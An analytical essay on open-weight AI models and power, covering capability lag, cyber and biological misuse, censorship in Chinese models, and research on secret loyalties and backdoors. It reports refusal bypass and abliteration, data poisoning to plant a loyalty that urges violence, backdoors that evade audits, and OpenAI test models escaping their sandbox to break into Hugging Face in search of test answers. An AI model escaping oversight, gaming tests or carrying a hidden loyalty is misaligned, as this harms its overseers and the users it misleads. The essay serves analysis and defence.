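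A leading AI company also has models that nobody else can download or rent. Raschka points out that laboratories' private models may have reached the scores he compares before their public ones did, so their lead over the public may be longer than any published lag. A state might own less compute than the largest companies, but it can buy more, or order a company to provide it. It also has tax records, intercepted messages and people who can act on what an AI finds.

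### Whether citizens need equal AI

Advocates of ownership often write as if citizens need AI comparable to their rulers'. Zuckerberg's example of the superintelligent lawyer depends on both sides having one. If citizens do need comparable AI, open weights can't provide it, because a release gives everyone the same model but not the same computing power to run it, and the model is already months old.

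Alternatively, citizens may need only enough AI to notice abuses and organise against them. The analyst firm RedMonk takes a similar view of business users. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), RedMonk thinks the important question is whether a model is good enough for practical work. RedMonk uses the hosted models of November 2025 as one guide to that level and judges that open models reached it between April and July 2026.

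For many political jobs, having enough AI capability seems to matter more than having as much as the government. In the hidden payment example, an association that makes a hundred attempts finds the payment almost every time, so a government that makes ten thousand gains almost nothing more. Translating leaflets, reading a budget and drafting an appeal against an eviction are also jobs of this kind, because they don't get harder when the government buys a better model.

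Watching a government can also take much less computing than watching a population. Suppose a country has 10 million people who each send 50 messages a day, at 30 tokens per message. Reading them all would take 15 billion tokens a day, or about $9.5 million a year at DeepSeek's price. If the country's government signs 10,000 contracts a year, each 50 pages long, an association could have a model read every page for about $600. Both figures are illustrative, and the first shows how cheap mass surveillance has become. But citizens with very little compute could still check all of the government's contracts, provided that it publishes them.

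Parity matters more when the other side can respond. An official who knows that citizens have good AI can use better AI to hide a bribe among thousands of plausible payments. A government's lawyers can find answers to an AI-written lawsuit, and its censors can learn to recognise text from a popular model. A similar problem arises when auditors check a company's AI for a secret loyalty, as Forethought wants them to do. In these cases, a model that is good enough this year may not be good enough next year.

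The jobs that a model somewhat behind the frontier can do seem more important for restraining rulers. If rulers depend mainly on other people's cooperation, citizens need to learn what is happening and act together, and such a model can help with both. Jobs that need equally capable AI have to go to institutions with comparable computers and a legal right to inspect, such as courts' technical experts, auditors or another country's regulators.

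### Six months under slow and fast progress

How much a lag in months matters for power depends on how fast models improve. One measure of their ability is the length of task, in human working hours, that they complete in half of attempts. If that length doubles every *d* months, a frontier model handles tasks 2^(6/*d*) times as long as a model six months behind.

| How often the frontier's task length doubles | Frontier task length compared with a model six months behind |
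|---|---|
| Every 12 months | 1.4 times |
| Every 5.5 months | 2.1 times |
| Every 3 months | 4 times |
| Every month | 64 times |

The second row uses Mozilla's estimate for closed models, which Tom's Hardware reported in September. Mozilla also calculated that open models were doubling faster, every 3.9 months, and were 4.4 months behind. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. That is hard to believe because some of the best open models learn partly from the outputs of closed ones, and scores since September suggest the opposite. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

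If AI progresses slowly, a six-month lag is a minor disadvantage. Citizens in 2027 would use roughly the same AI their rulers used in 2026, and the larger difference between them would be in compute and data. If progress stopped altogether, open models would eventually catch up, and only the difference in compute and data would remain.

Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). That drop gives some idea of how fast AI is now advancing. Mowshowitz wrote that open models were fewer months behind than before, "but the months are denser now".

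Alexander finds the lag reassuring for a different reason. If the leading companies' AI is safe, their six-month lead gives them time to warn everyone about dangerous open models and prepare for them. But a company or government that wanted to seize power would have the same six months before the public had anything similar. If AI progresses quickly, that could be long enough to replace the officials and soldiers whose refusal might have stopped it. A better open model would then arrive too late, and citizens would have to rely on whatever rules and organisations they had already built with the weaker one.

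## Whether released models help attackers more than defenders

Citizens and most criminals lack a model as good as their government's until someone releases one with open weights, and then both groups get it on the same day. Whether that does more harm than good depends on the crime. Hacking, biological weapons, sexual images and fraud differ so much that evidence about one is of little use in judging the others.

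### What a release adds

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and their co-authors set out a way to judge marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Anyone who thinks open models will increase a particular harm should take six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm happens without open models.
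3. Establish how well existing defences work.
4. Look for evidence that open models make the harm worse.
5. Work out how easily defenders could respond.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

A model that accurately describes a pandemic virus looks alarming at the first step, but much less so at the fourth if Wikipedia has the same description. When Kapoor and his co-authors checked seven earlier studies of misuse, six had left at least one step incomplete. None of those six could show on its own that open models had increased the danger, though the gaps didn't make the studies wrong.

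They also applied the test themselves, and judged the marginal risk low for finding flaws in software and considerable for faked sexual images. In judging the software risk low, they assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and that the balance wouldn't change dramatically as models improved. Both assumptions were reasonable in 2024.

The answer also depends on what a new model is compared with. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, it fine-tuned a version for malicious tasks and concluded that the model wasn't substantially more dangerous than those already available. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this standard is a "moving target". Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba had released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests. If each release is 5% more dangerous than the one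 before, each looks acceptable, yet the fifteenth is about twice as dangerous as the first. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore tells developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each model.

### Computer intrusion

Criminals use AI to break into computers. *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes a campaign whose victims included Harvard University and the investment firm SoftBank. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google's researchers found an AI agent that wrote and launched attacks without a person involved. But criminals' use of AI doesn't show that they need open weights, and a victim often can't tell whether an attacker used an open-weight or a closed model.

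Many attackers use the same hosted products as everyone else. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analysed records from the computers of attackers who had been running tools such as Claude Code and Gemini. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that other criminals hijack models whose owners have left them open to the internet, including self-hosted ones. The owner pays for the computing, and the criminal avoids being banned by a provider. The security company Symantec set up a decoy server that received more than 127,000 outside requests, most of them from people or programs looking for models or trying stolen passwords.

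In one of the clearest cases involving an open-weight model, Ukraine's computer emergency team reported in July 2025 that it had found malicious software that ran commands generated by Alibaba's Qwen model. The team linked the software, with moderate confidence, to Russian military intelligence. The software reached Qwen through an online service at Hugging Face, which could have cut off its access. Hugging Face could not have done this if the attackers had run Qwen on their own computers, as open weights allow.

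People who run their own AI have also become targets. Researchers found more than 575 malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, and harmful files disguised as models on Hugging Face, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026). OpenClaw is the kind of agent that the Human Rights Foundation teaches activists to use. An activist who runs AI without a provider takes on security work that the provider would otherwise do.

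Tests give a better idea of what open models could do for criminals. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI also gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and counted how often it could turn a flaw into full control.

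*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) uses the same set of Chrome flaws to compare Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public in April. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks, as The Straits Times reported in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

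| Test in 2026 | Open-weight model | Leading hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network, average step reached out of 32 | Kimi K3: 17 | 28.5 |
| Simulated network, complete attacks in 10 attempts | Kimi K3: 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |
| Chrome flaws turned into full control, July | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Chrome flaws, successful attempts, September | GLM-5.3: 50 of 410 | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
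| Irregular's multi-stage attacks | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a different set of tests |

The figures in the fourth row come from *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in alarming people about open weights, though CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. The testers used different set-ups, so small differences between their results may not mean much. Still, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the browser software in July, and by September an open model did so in 12% of attempts.

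None of these tests closely resembles an attack on a well-run company. The simulated network has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted way in. Tests can also overstate a model's skill. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that, in a separate test by Irregular, GLM-5.3 reproduced memorised code in about 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined, although they had told it not to.

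Cost is a bigger worry, because cheap attacks can reach many victims. AISI put the price of one long attack attempt on its simulated network at about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the Claude models it tested. Kumari reports that a smaller version of GLM-5.3 turned two publicly known browser flaws into a working attack for $20.40, with 20 minutes of a person's attention. The safeguards are also weak. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time in Fasano and colleagues' tests, and the model refused none of Irregular's tasks. The 2024 conclusion that open models add little risk here is probably out of date.

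Defenders can use the same models, and they know their own systems better than an intruder does. But an attacker needs only one flaw. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws, and a search with a given model has a 90% chance of finding each one. If the owner searches first and fixes everything the model finds, an attacker whose search is independent still has about an 85% chance of finding a flaw the owner missed. If the attacker's search finds exactly the same flaws as the owner's, that chance is zero. Real searches fall between these two cases, so defenders benefit from searching first, and benefit more if their model is better than the attacker's.

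The balance also depends on who the attacker is. A powerful state already has skilled hackers and can get strong models of its own, so publishing GLM-5.3 adds little to its ability to attack an opposition party. The party gains a free model that can check its software, but small criminal gangs and poorer governments without their own models also benefit from the release. A release can therefore make citizens safer from a powerful state but less safe from criminals.

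### The Hugging Face break-in

Advocates of open weights often cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, when staff turned to GLM-5.2 after hosted models refused to help them investigate. OpenAI's models had got into the company's internal systems over a weekend and stolen passwords and some data. Hugging Face's own AI tools detected the break-in, and staff then had to reconstruct it from a log of more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the hosted models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused. Fable 5 had returned to the market about two weeks earlier with a stricter filter.

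GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face's staff decode most of the attacker's encrypted instructions, according to the company's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The company says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that the passwords in the log never left its own machines.

Five days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models responsible were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals to measure how well they could hack. The models found an unknown flaw that let them out of the test environment and onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

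So safeguards on hosted models can lock out a defender during an emergency, and a model on the defender's own machines avoids this. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that open source is the fastest way to give every defender what attackers have. David Sacks concluded that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones do without difficulty. But Delangue's business depends on open models, and in its own, more careful account of the incident, his company calls the experience "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

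Some accounts also give GLM-5.2 too much credit. According to the written disclosure, it did the forensic analysis after other tools had detected the attack, but Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* quotes an interview in which another executive said it had helped to contain the attack very quickly. The attacker was also unusual in that most of its actions failed, Fortune (2026) reported, and an employee who worked on the investigation said it "wasn't trying to break things".

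The attack was carried out by models that a company hosted itself, with reduced safeguards, rather than by criminals or a downloaded model. It therefore provides very little evidence about what happens when criminals download a model, and banning open weights wouldn't have stopped it.

OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders more help with security work. If it had done so before July, Hugging Face's staff might not have needed GLM-5.2. Such programmes may be enough for large companies. They are less satisfactory for a small newspaper that nobody has thought to approve, or for an opposition party in a country where the provider wants to stay on good terms with the government. Such groups would need their own model ready before an attack, as Hugging Face now advises.

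### Biological weapons

Early studies found little sign that chatbots helped people plan biological attacks. Kapoor and his co-authors cite two from 2024 in which people with a language model were no better at finding dangerous information than people with only the internet. They add that information may not be the main obstacle to such an attack.

Models have improved a lot since then. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says leading models now do better than experts with doctorates at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to AI models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet.

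Results in a real laboratory are much less dramatic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI or with the internet alone on a series of tasks resembling the steps for making a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

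That range includes both slight harm and a large benefit, so the trial is weak evidence that AI is harmless in this setting. It does suggest that a novice can read good advice and still lack the manual skill to follow it. The hosted models in the trial are now more than a year old, and the best open-weight models have since surpassed them on general tests. The trial is therefore a rough guide to how much help a novice could get from a downloaded model today, but not next year.

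Past biological attacks mostly failed. Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its several attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin killed nobody, and it then turned to nerve gas. In 1984 an Oregon cult contaminated restaurant food with salmonella and made 751 people ill, but nobody died. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory.

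This record could mean that such weapons are very hard to make and few people want them, or that would-be killers have been held back by mistakes that a knowledgeable adviser would catch. Aum's anthrax, for example, was a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. If the second explanation is right, past failures are a poor guide to a future in which everyone has such an adviser. The laboratory trial slightly supports the first explanation and the troubleshooting tests support the second, but neither is conclusive.

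Safeguards on hosted models catch some people. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that it had found and banned accounts using Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development", CBS News reported. A downloaded model has no such monitoring. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2, even with its safeguards in place, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

Defence is also slower in biology than in computing. A software company can write a fix in a day and send it to a billion phones. Moderna designed its COVID vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators didn't authorise the first vaccines for wide use until December, and most of the world waited longer. AI can shorten the design stage, which was already short, far more easily than it can shorten human trials or build factories. This is a good reason to accept Amodei's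 claim that wide access may favour the attacker in biology.

Some defences don't depend on knowing the virus in advance. Companies that make DNA can screen their orders, governments can stockpile good masks, and building owners can clean the air. None of these requires the public to have a strong biology model, so publishing one would give a private citizen almost no new protection. The argument that defenders get the same tool is therefore weakest for this harm.

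### Sexual images and fraud

Open models are already doing harm on a large scale through fake sexual images. People could make such images before, with Photoshop or simpler AI, and Kapoor and his co-authors mention one automated service that had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open image models made it much easier for people without any skill to target a particular person, using only a laptop.

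Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, which finds child sexual abuse imagery and has it removed, counted 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. It had warned in 2023 that offenders were using open image models on their own computers. Its figures include only what its analysts find, so more searching may explain part of the increase, but it could hardly explain a rise that large.

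American figures need more careful interpretation. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 485,000 reports connected with AI in the first half of 2025, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. But Bloomberg later reported that most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found abuse images in training data it had collected. Those reports don't show how many abuse images people made with AI.

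Hosted models can cause the same harm. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days around New Year 2026, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. xAI restricted the feature after governments objected, but nobody can restrict an image model that thousands of people have on their own computers.

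This is the best evidence that releasing weights can cause serious and lasting harm. It is weaker evidence for restricting the next Kimi or GLM, because the image models that offenders use are small, some are years old, and a ban on new frontier models would leave them in circulation. Kapoor and his co-authors think it is more practical to act against the versions people have adapted for this purpose and the sites that spread the pictures.

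Fraud losses are also large, but their connection to open weights is less clear. The FBI's complaint centre received about 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $900 million, or roughly 4% of all reported losses. Victims often don't know whether AI was involved, so the true share could be much higher. The figures also don't distinguish downloaded models from hosted ones.

A hosted model's safeguards do little to stop a fraudster, because a request for a polite email about an unpaid invoice looks innocent whoever sends it, and any chatbot will write one. Spam filters and bank checks examine the message or the payment, regardless of who or what wrote the message. Running a model privately may help fraudsters more with voice cloning, since a hosted service can require proof that the speaker agreed. Overall, though, losing open models would probably inconvenience fraudsters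 less than it would Gladstein's dissident.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Since users can remove a model's refusals, developers have looked for protections that still work after release. The most promising so far is filtering the training data.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained small language models from scratch, removing documents about dangerous biology from the training data for some of them. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, as an attacker might, using up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after training, and they were no worse at unrelated subjects.

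The filter did not stop the model from using the missing information when a user supplied it in a prompt, and a model connected to a search engine might find it by itself. Filtering therefore protects best against novices who don't know what to look for, who are also the people Amodei worries about most. It protects less against a trained biologist who has the relevant papers. The models also had only 6.9 billion weights. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many, and a model that large might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

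Moonshot tried the same approach with hacking. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October. Filtering doubled the number of tasks the model failed, but the model Moonshot released was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33%. The filter removed about a sixth of the improvement between the two models.

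This fits the idea that hacking is mostly good programming put to bad use. A developer can remove texts about attacks from the training data, but removing the ability to read code and notice mistakes would ruin the model for everybody. Knowledge of how to handle a dangerous biological virus is more specialised, and most users would never miss it. Filtering therefore looks most useful for biological knowledge, which is also where releasing a model is most dangerous, and a developer who publishes a strong model without trying it has little excuse.

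### Giving defenders a head start

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, would rather prepare for dangerous AI abilities to spread than try to stop their spread. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she writes that the first model with a new ability is extremely expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. To contain the ability, governments would have to control more and more computers and watch more and more people. However, there is a delay between when a leading developer reaches an ability and when anyone can have it cheaply. Toner calls this delay an *adaptation buffer* and wants societies to use it to strengthen their defences.

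The capability lag of open-weight models is a rough measure of how long the buffer lasts. AISI similarly describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who already have the best hosted models.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is the closest example of a trial of giving defenders early access. Selected defenders got the model in April and used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which had roughly similar ability on the Chrome test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai's gradual release delayed the weights by only two weeks.

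Finding a flaw protects nobody until the people who run the software install a fix. Suppose 10,000 organisations use a faulty program. If half of the remaining unpatched organisations install the fix each month, about 156 are still exposed after six months. If half do so every three months, 2,500 are still exposed. A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw was. In one campaign that Help Net Security describes, a working attack on a program was public the day after its makers released the fix.

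The organisations that are slow to install updates are likely to be small, such as local papers, union branches and town election offices. They help keep power in check, which is part of the reason for wanting open weights. A buffer would help them more if public money paid somebody to install their updates, or if their software updated itself.

Biology needs a longer buffer than computing because four to seven months is enough to repair a browser but not to test and manufacture a vaccine. It would be enough to extend DNA screening only if lawmakers had already prepared the rules, so most of the preparation has to happen before a dangerous model exists. The buffer for abusive images ended years ago.

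A longer head start gives ordinary defenders more time to prepare for criminals, but it also leaves them exposed for longer to whoever got the model first, which could include a government that wants to hack its opponents. Forethought's proposal to have several parties watch how such a model is used would reduce that danger.

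## Whose purposes a downloaded model serves

No company can cut off a model that runs on a citizen's own machine, or read what the citizen asks it. The model can still serve its maker's purposes, because the maker decided what it would learn, what it would refuse and how it would describe disputed events, and every copy reflects those decisions. Police forces and armies can also download the same file, and the maker can't stop them.

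### Censorship that comes with the file

Most of the strongest downloadable models are Chinese. An essay in Blaze Media (2026) listed the four that led one index in mid-2026. All four came from China, as does Kimi K3.1 Pro, which led in December. Chinese rules require AI services for the public to "adhere to the core socialist values". Developers must register a service before launching it, and they had registered 611 by November 2025, according to CEIAS, a think tank that studies Asia.

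A developer can obey these rules with a filter on its own website, but downloaded weights don't include that filter. It can also train the restrictions into the model, so that every copy has them. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research that suggests DeepSeek's R1 was trained this way. R1's censorship appeared in several languages, and also in other models trained on R1's outputs.

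In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and foreign models. According to CEIAS, the Chinese models refused between 30% and 60% of the questions, and the Western models refused at most 3%. The gap shrank on less sensitive questions, so general caution in the Chinese models doesn't fully explain it.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more precise experiment that changed only the place names. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, set each one in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, and counted refusals. Some requests asked for help organising people, and others only for help expressing an opinion.

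| Share of requests refused, in English | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Organising people | Expressing an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86% | 24% | 60% | 33% |
| Four American models | 23% | 0% | 15% | 0.5% |
| Two small open-weight models, one from each country | 37% | 22% | 49% | 6% |

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 planned a petition for a Canadian city, but for the same petition in Chinese cities it pointed the user to official channels. The Chinese models even refused 54% of requests to organise people in *support* of the government. Research has found that Chinese internet censors have the same priority, often tolerating criticism but removing posts that could bring a crowd together. This is a problem for Gladstein's dissident if she lives in China, because private AI looked most useful for organising.

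The foreign cities included Washington and Atlanta, so the American models showed no sign of shielding their own government in this test. In Chinese, the Chinese models' gap between home and abroad fell from 62 points to about 20, partly because they gave evasive answers instead of refusing outright. Liu and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of the weights from those of the providers' filters.

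*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) avoided that problem by running everything on one gaming graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory. Ko tested Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, from the American company NVIDIA. Each model judged pairs of opposing statements, most of them about Taiwan. A score of +1 meant that the model always took Taiwan's side, and −1 that it always took Beijing's. Ko gave the statements in English and in Chinese, with the same Chinese wording written in both the Traditional characters used in Taiwan and the Simplified characters used in mainland China.

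NVIDIA's model scored +0.58 in Traditional characters and +0.05 in Simplified. When Ko asked whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, the probability of a "yes" was 6% in Traditional characters and 91% in Simplified. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and his choice of which side to count as correct isn't neutral. But whatever one's view of Taiwan's status, the answer to the same question shouldn't depend on which characters it is written in.

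Chinese regulators don't supervise NVIDIA, so the slant probably came from the training data. In 740,000 Chinese web documents, Ko found that Simplified text about Taiwan used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as Traditional text did. NVIDIA also lists training data generated by Chinese models, though Ko couldn't tell whether that data contributed to the slant. Leading hosted models have a similar weakness. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that researchers found GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A government that controls what people publish in a language can therefore influence models it has no power to regulate.

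How much bias a user encounters depends on the language as well as the model. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, reports that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. European models have problems too. When an Estonian state institute tested 60 models on Russian propaganda, the best one from France's Mistral ranked 47th, according to a newsletter from the Human Rights Foundation (HRF).

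American models also carry a national outlook. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, looking for patterns that only one of them had. One pattern in Qwen matched the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and strengthening it increased censorship while weakening it reduced censorship. Llama had a pattern for "American exceptionalism", and strengthening it made the model assert American superiority. Weakening it had no clear effect, so the Llama result is weaker evidence of how the model normally behaves.

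### What "uncensored" versions keep

Anyone who dislikes a downloaded model's politics can try to change them. Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to remove its censorship, using about 40,000 prompts on some 300 banned topics. In 2025, Can Rager, Chris Wendler and their co-authors searched a 70-billion-weight version of the retrained model for forbidden subjects. They found no censorship at full precision, but some of the party-line refusals came back when they quantised the model, which is how most people fit one onto a home computer.

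Many people download versions that hobbyists have "abliterated". The hobbyist compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, finds the direction in which the two differ, and edits the weights so that the model can't use that direction to refuse. The edit adds no information. In Ko's test, it removed all of Qwen's refusals to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and moved Qwen's scores 0.21 to 0.34 points towards Taiwan's side. But the edited Qwen still affirmed, in all three scripts, that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, and it still used Beijing's official names for the events of 1989 without attributing them to Beijing. Abliteration hardly changed NVIDIA's model.

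An edited model may even mislead people more than one that refuses, since a refusal at least shows the user that something is missing. The researcher Clément Dumas has noticed that versions of Qwen trained to be purely helpful often give pro-party answers, and he suspects that the further training only exposes what the refusals had hidden. He presents this as an anecdote.

Simple instructions worked much better than editing. Four sentences placed before each conversation raised the edited Qwen's score to between +0.93 and +0.97 in every script. A user can therefore correct a bias in a minute, but only if they already suspect it.

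### Secret loyalties

Anyone who asks the right question can see the biases described so far. A *secret loyalty* is harder to find because somebody has hidden it. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines it as a deliberately planted, undisclosed orientation that makes a model advance the interests of a particular actor, such as a state, a company or one executive. Its simplest relative is a *backdoor*, in which a fixed word or phrase triggers a fixed behaviour. At the other extreme, a model would look for chances to help the actor in every conversation.

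The nearest thing to a real case is Grok 4, xAI's chatbot, which in July 2025 turned out to be looking up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. xAI said this was unintended.

Others besides the maker could tamper with a model. *AI Integrity* (2026) considers foreign states, disgruntled employees and terrorists who plant material in public datasets. Research cited in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to put a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights. Forethought worries most about the leaders of AI companies. An executive could have AI systems build a hidden loyalty into later systems, which would pass it on until one of them was running part of an army.

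Lamerton and Roger built a model loyal to a certain politician to see whether auditors could catch it. They trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on about 60,000 invented conversations. The model was meant to encourage users with extreme views to act on them, even violently, when doing so would help the politician, and to behave normally otherwise. It gave this encouragement in about 70% of suitable conversations and almost never for a different politician.

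The auditors could only talk to the model, as customers of a hosted service do. They used five techniques, including asking directly and starting an answer for the model to finish. They never detected the loyalty, even when they knew what kind of conversation triggered it. When they knew whom the model served but not the trigger, the best technique worked 17% of the time. An auditor could try every combination, but even 200 politicians and 100 situations, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 400,000 conversations.

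Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI rate 100 random conversations from each dataset for anything worrying. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, seven conversations got the worst rating, and five of those were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, three conversations got the worst rating, and one of those was poisoned. These samples are tiny, but one such conversation is enough to start an investigation. Makers of open-weight models seldom publish their data, so outsiders usually can't run this test.

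### What an inspector can do with the weights

Inspectors who have a model's weights can do much more than converse with it. They can watch its internal activity and try millions of inputs without a provider limiting them. They can also use the file's digital fingerprint to confirm that they are all examining the same model. A finding about one copy stays valid for every identical copy, whereas a hosted model may change the day after an audit.

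Some results are encouraging. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that training a model on a narrow subject leaves marks in its internal activity that reveal the subject. This helps when someone has tampered with a known model and the original is available for comparison, but less when the maker planted the behaviour from the start and no clean version exists.

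Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger phrase in the weights, without running the model, for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The method failed when the backdoor was designed to defeat it, though traces of the trigger remained. The models had around 360 million weights, and Kimi K3 has nearly 8,000 times as many.

The largest test so far is less reassuring. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, made about 800 backdoored models and gave the inspector the weights and the type of bad behaviour to look for, but no training data. Three automated search methods never found the trigger. Trying some 24,000 tokens one at a time, on about 150 prompts each, to see which one set off the behaviour did work, but Hughes and colleagues had put the real trigger on the list. If the trigger were an unknown pair of tokens, the list would have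 to be 24,000 times as long. Some of their triggers were also a subject or a style of writing, which no list of words would contain.

Another scanner generates random text from a suspect model to see whether its trigger appears. When *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a model with a planted obsession with Harry Potter, only one output in 512 was related to Harry Potter.

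Inspectors with the weights can find a crude backdoor, especially if its author was careless, but a clean result doesn't prove that the model has no backdoor. Owners can't rely on retraining a suspect model either, because hidden behaviour has survived retraining in experiments. Nobody has shown that a leading open-weight model contains a secret political loyalty, but today's methods might not detect one.

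### When the user is a government

A government can use a released model for its own purposes by downloading it, even if the model has no hidden loyalty to that government. In June 2024 researchers from several Chinese institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Science, described an intelligence tool called ChatBIT that they had built on Meta's Llama 2. When Reuters reported this in November, Meta said the use was unauthorised, but had no way to stop it. Within days, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors. It isn't clear whether the Chinese army ever put ChatBIT into service.

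In a case from February 2025, OpenAI closed accounts that appeared to come from China. Their users had asked ChatGPT to fix the code of a social media monitoring tool, which they said reported on protests in Western countries to the Chinese authorities. Part of the tool seemed to run on Meta's Llama, which Meta had no similar way to withdraw because users can download the model and run it themselves.

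Chinese forces also use Chinese models. Reuters found about a dozen military procurement notices from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek, and the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that used it.

During the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, Nathan Lambert of Interconnects mentioned the worry that the department could use open models for anything it liked. He called this "a little cliche", but the worry is reasonable. Officials had to negotiate with Anthropic to use its model, but they don't need anyone's permission to use an open-weight model that is good enough for the job, and surveillance doesn't need the best AI.

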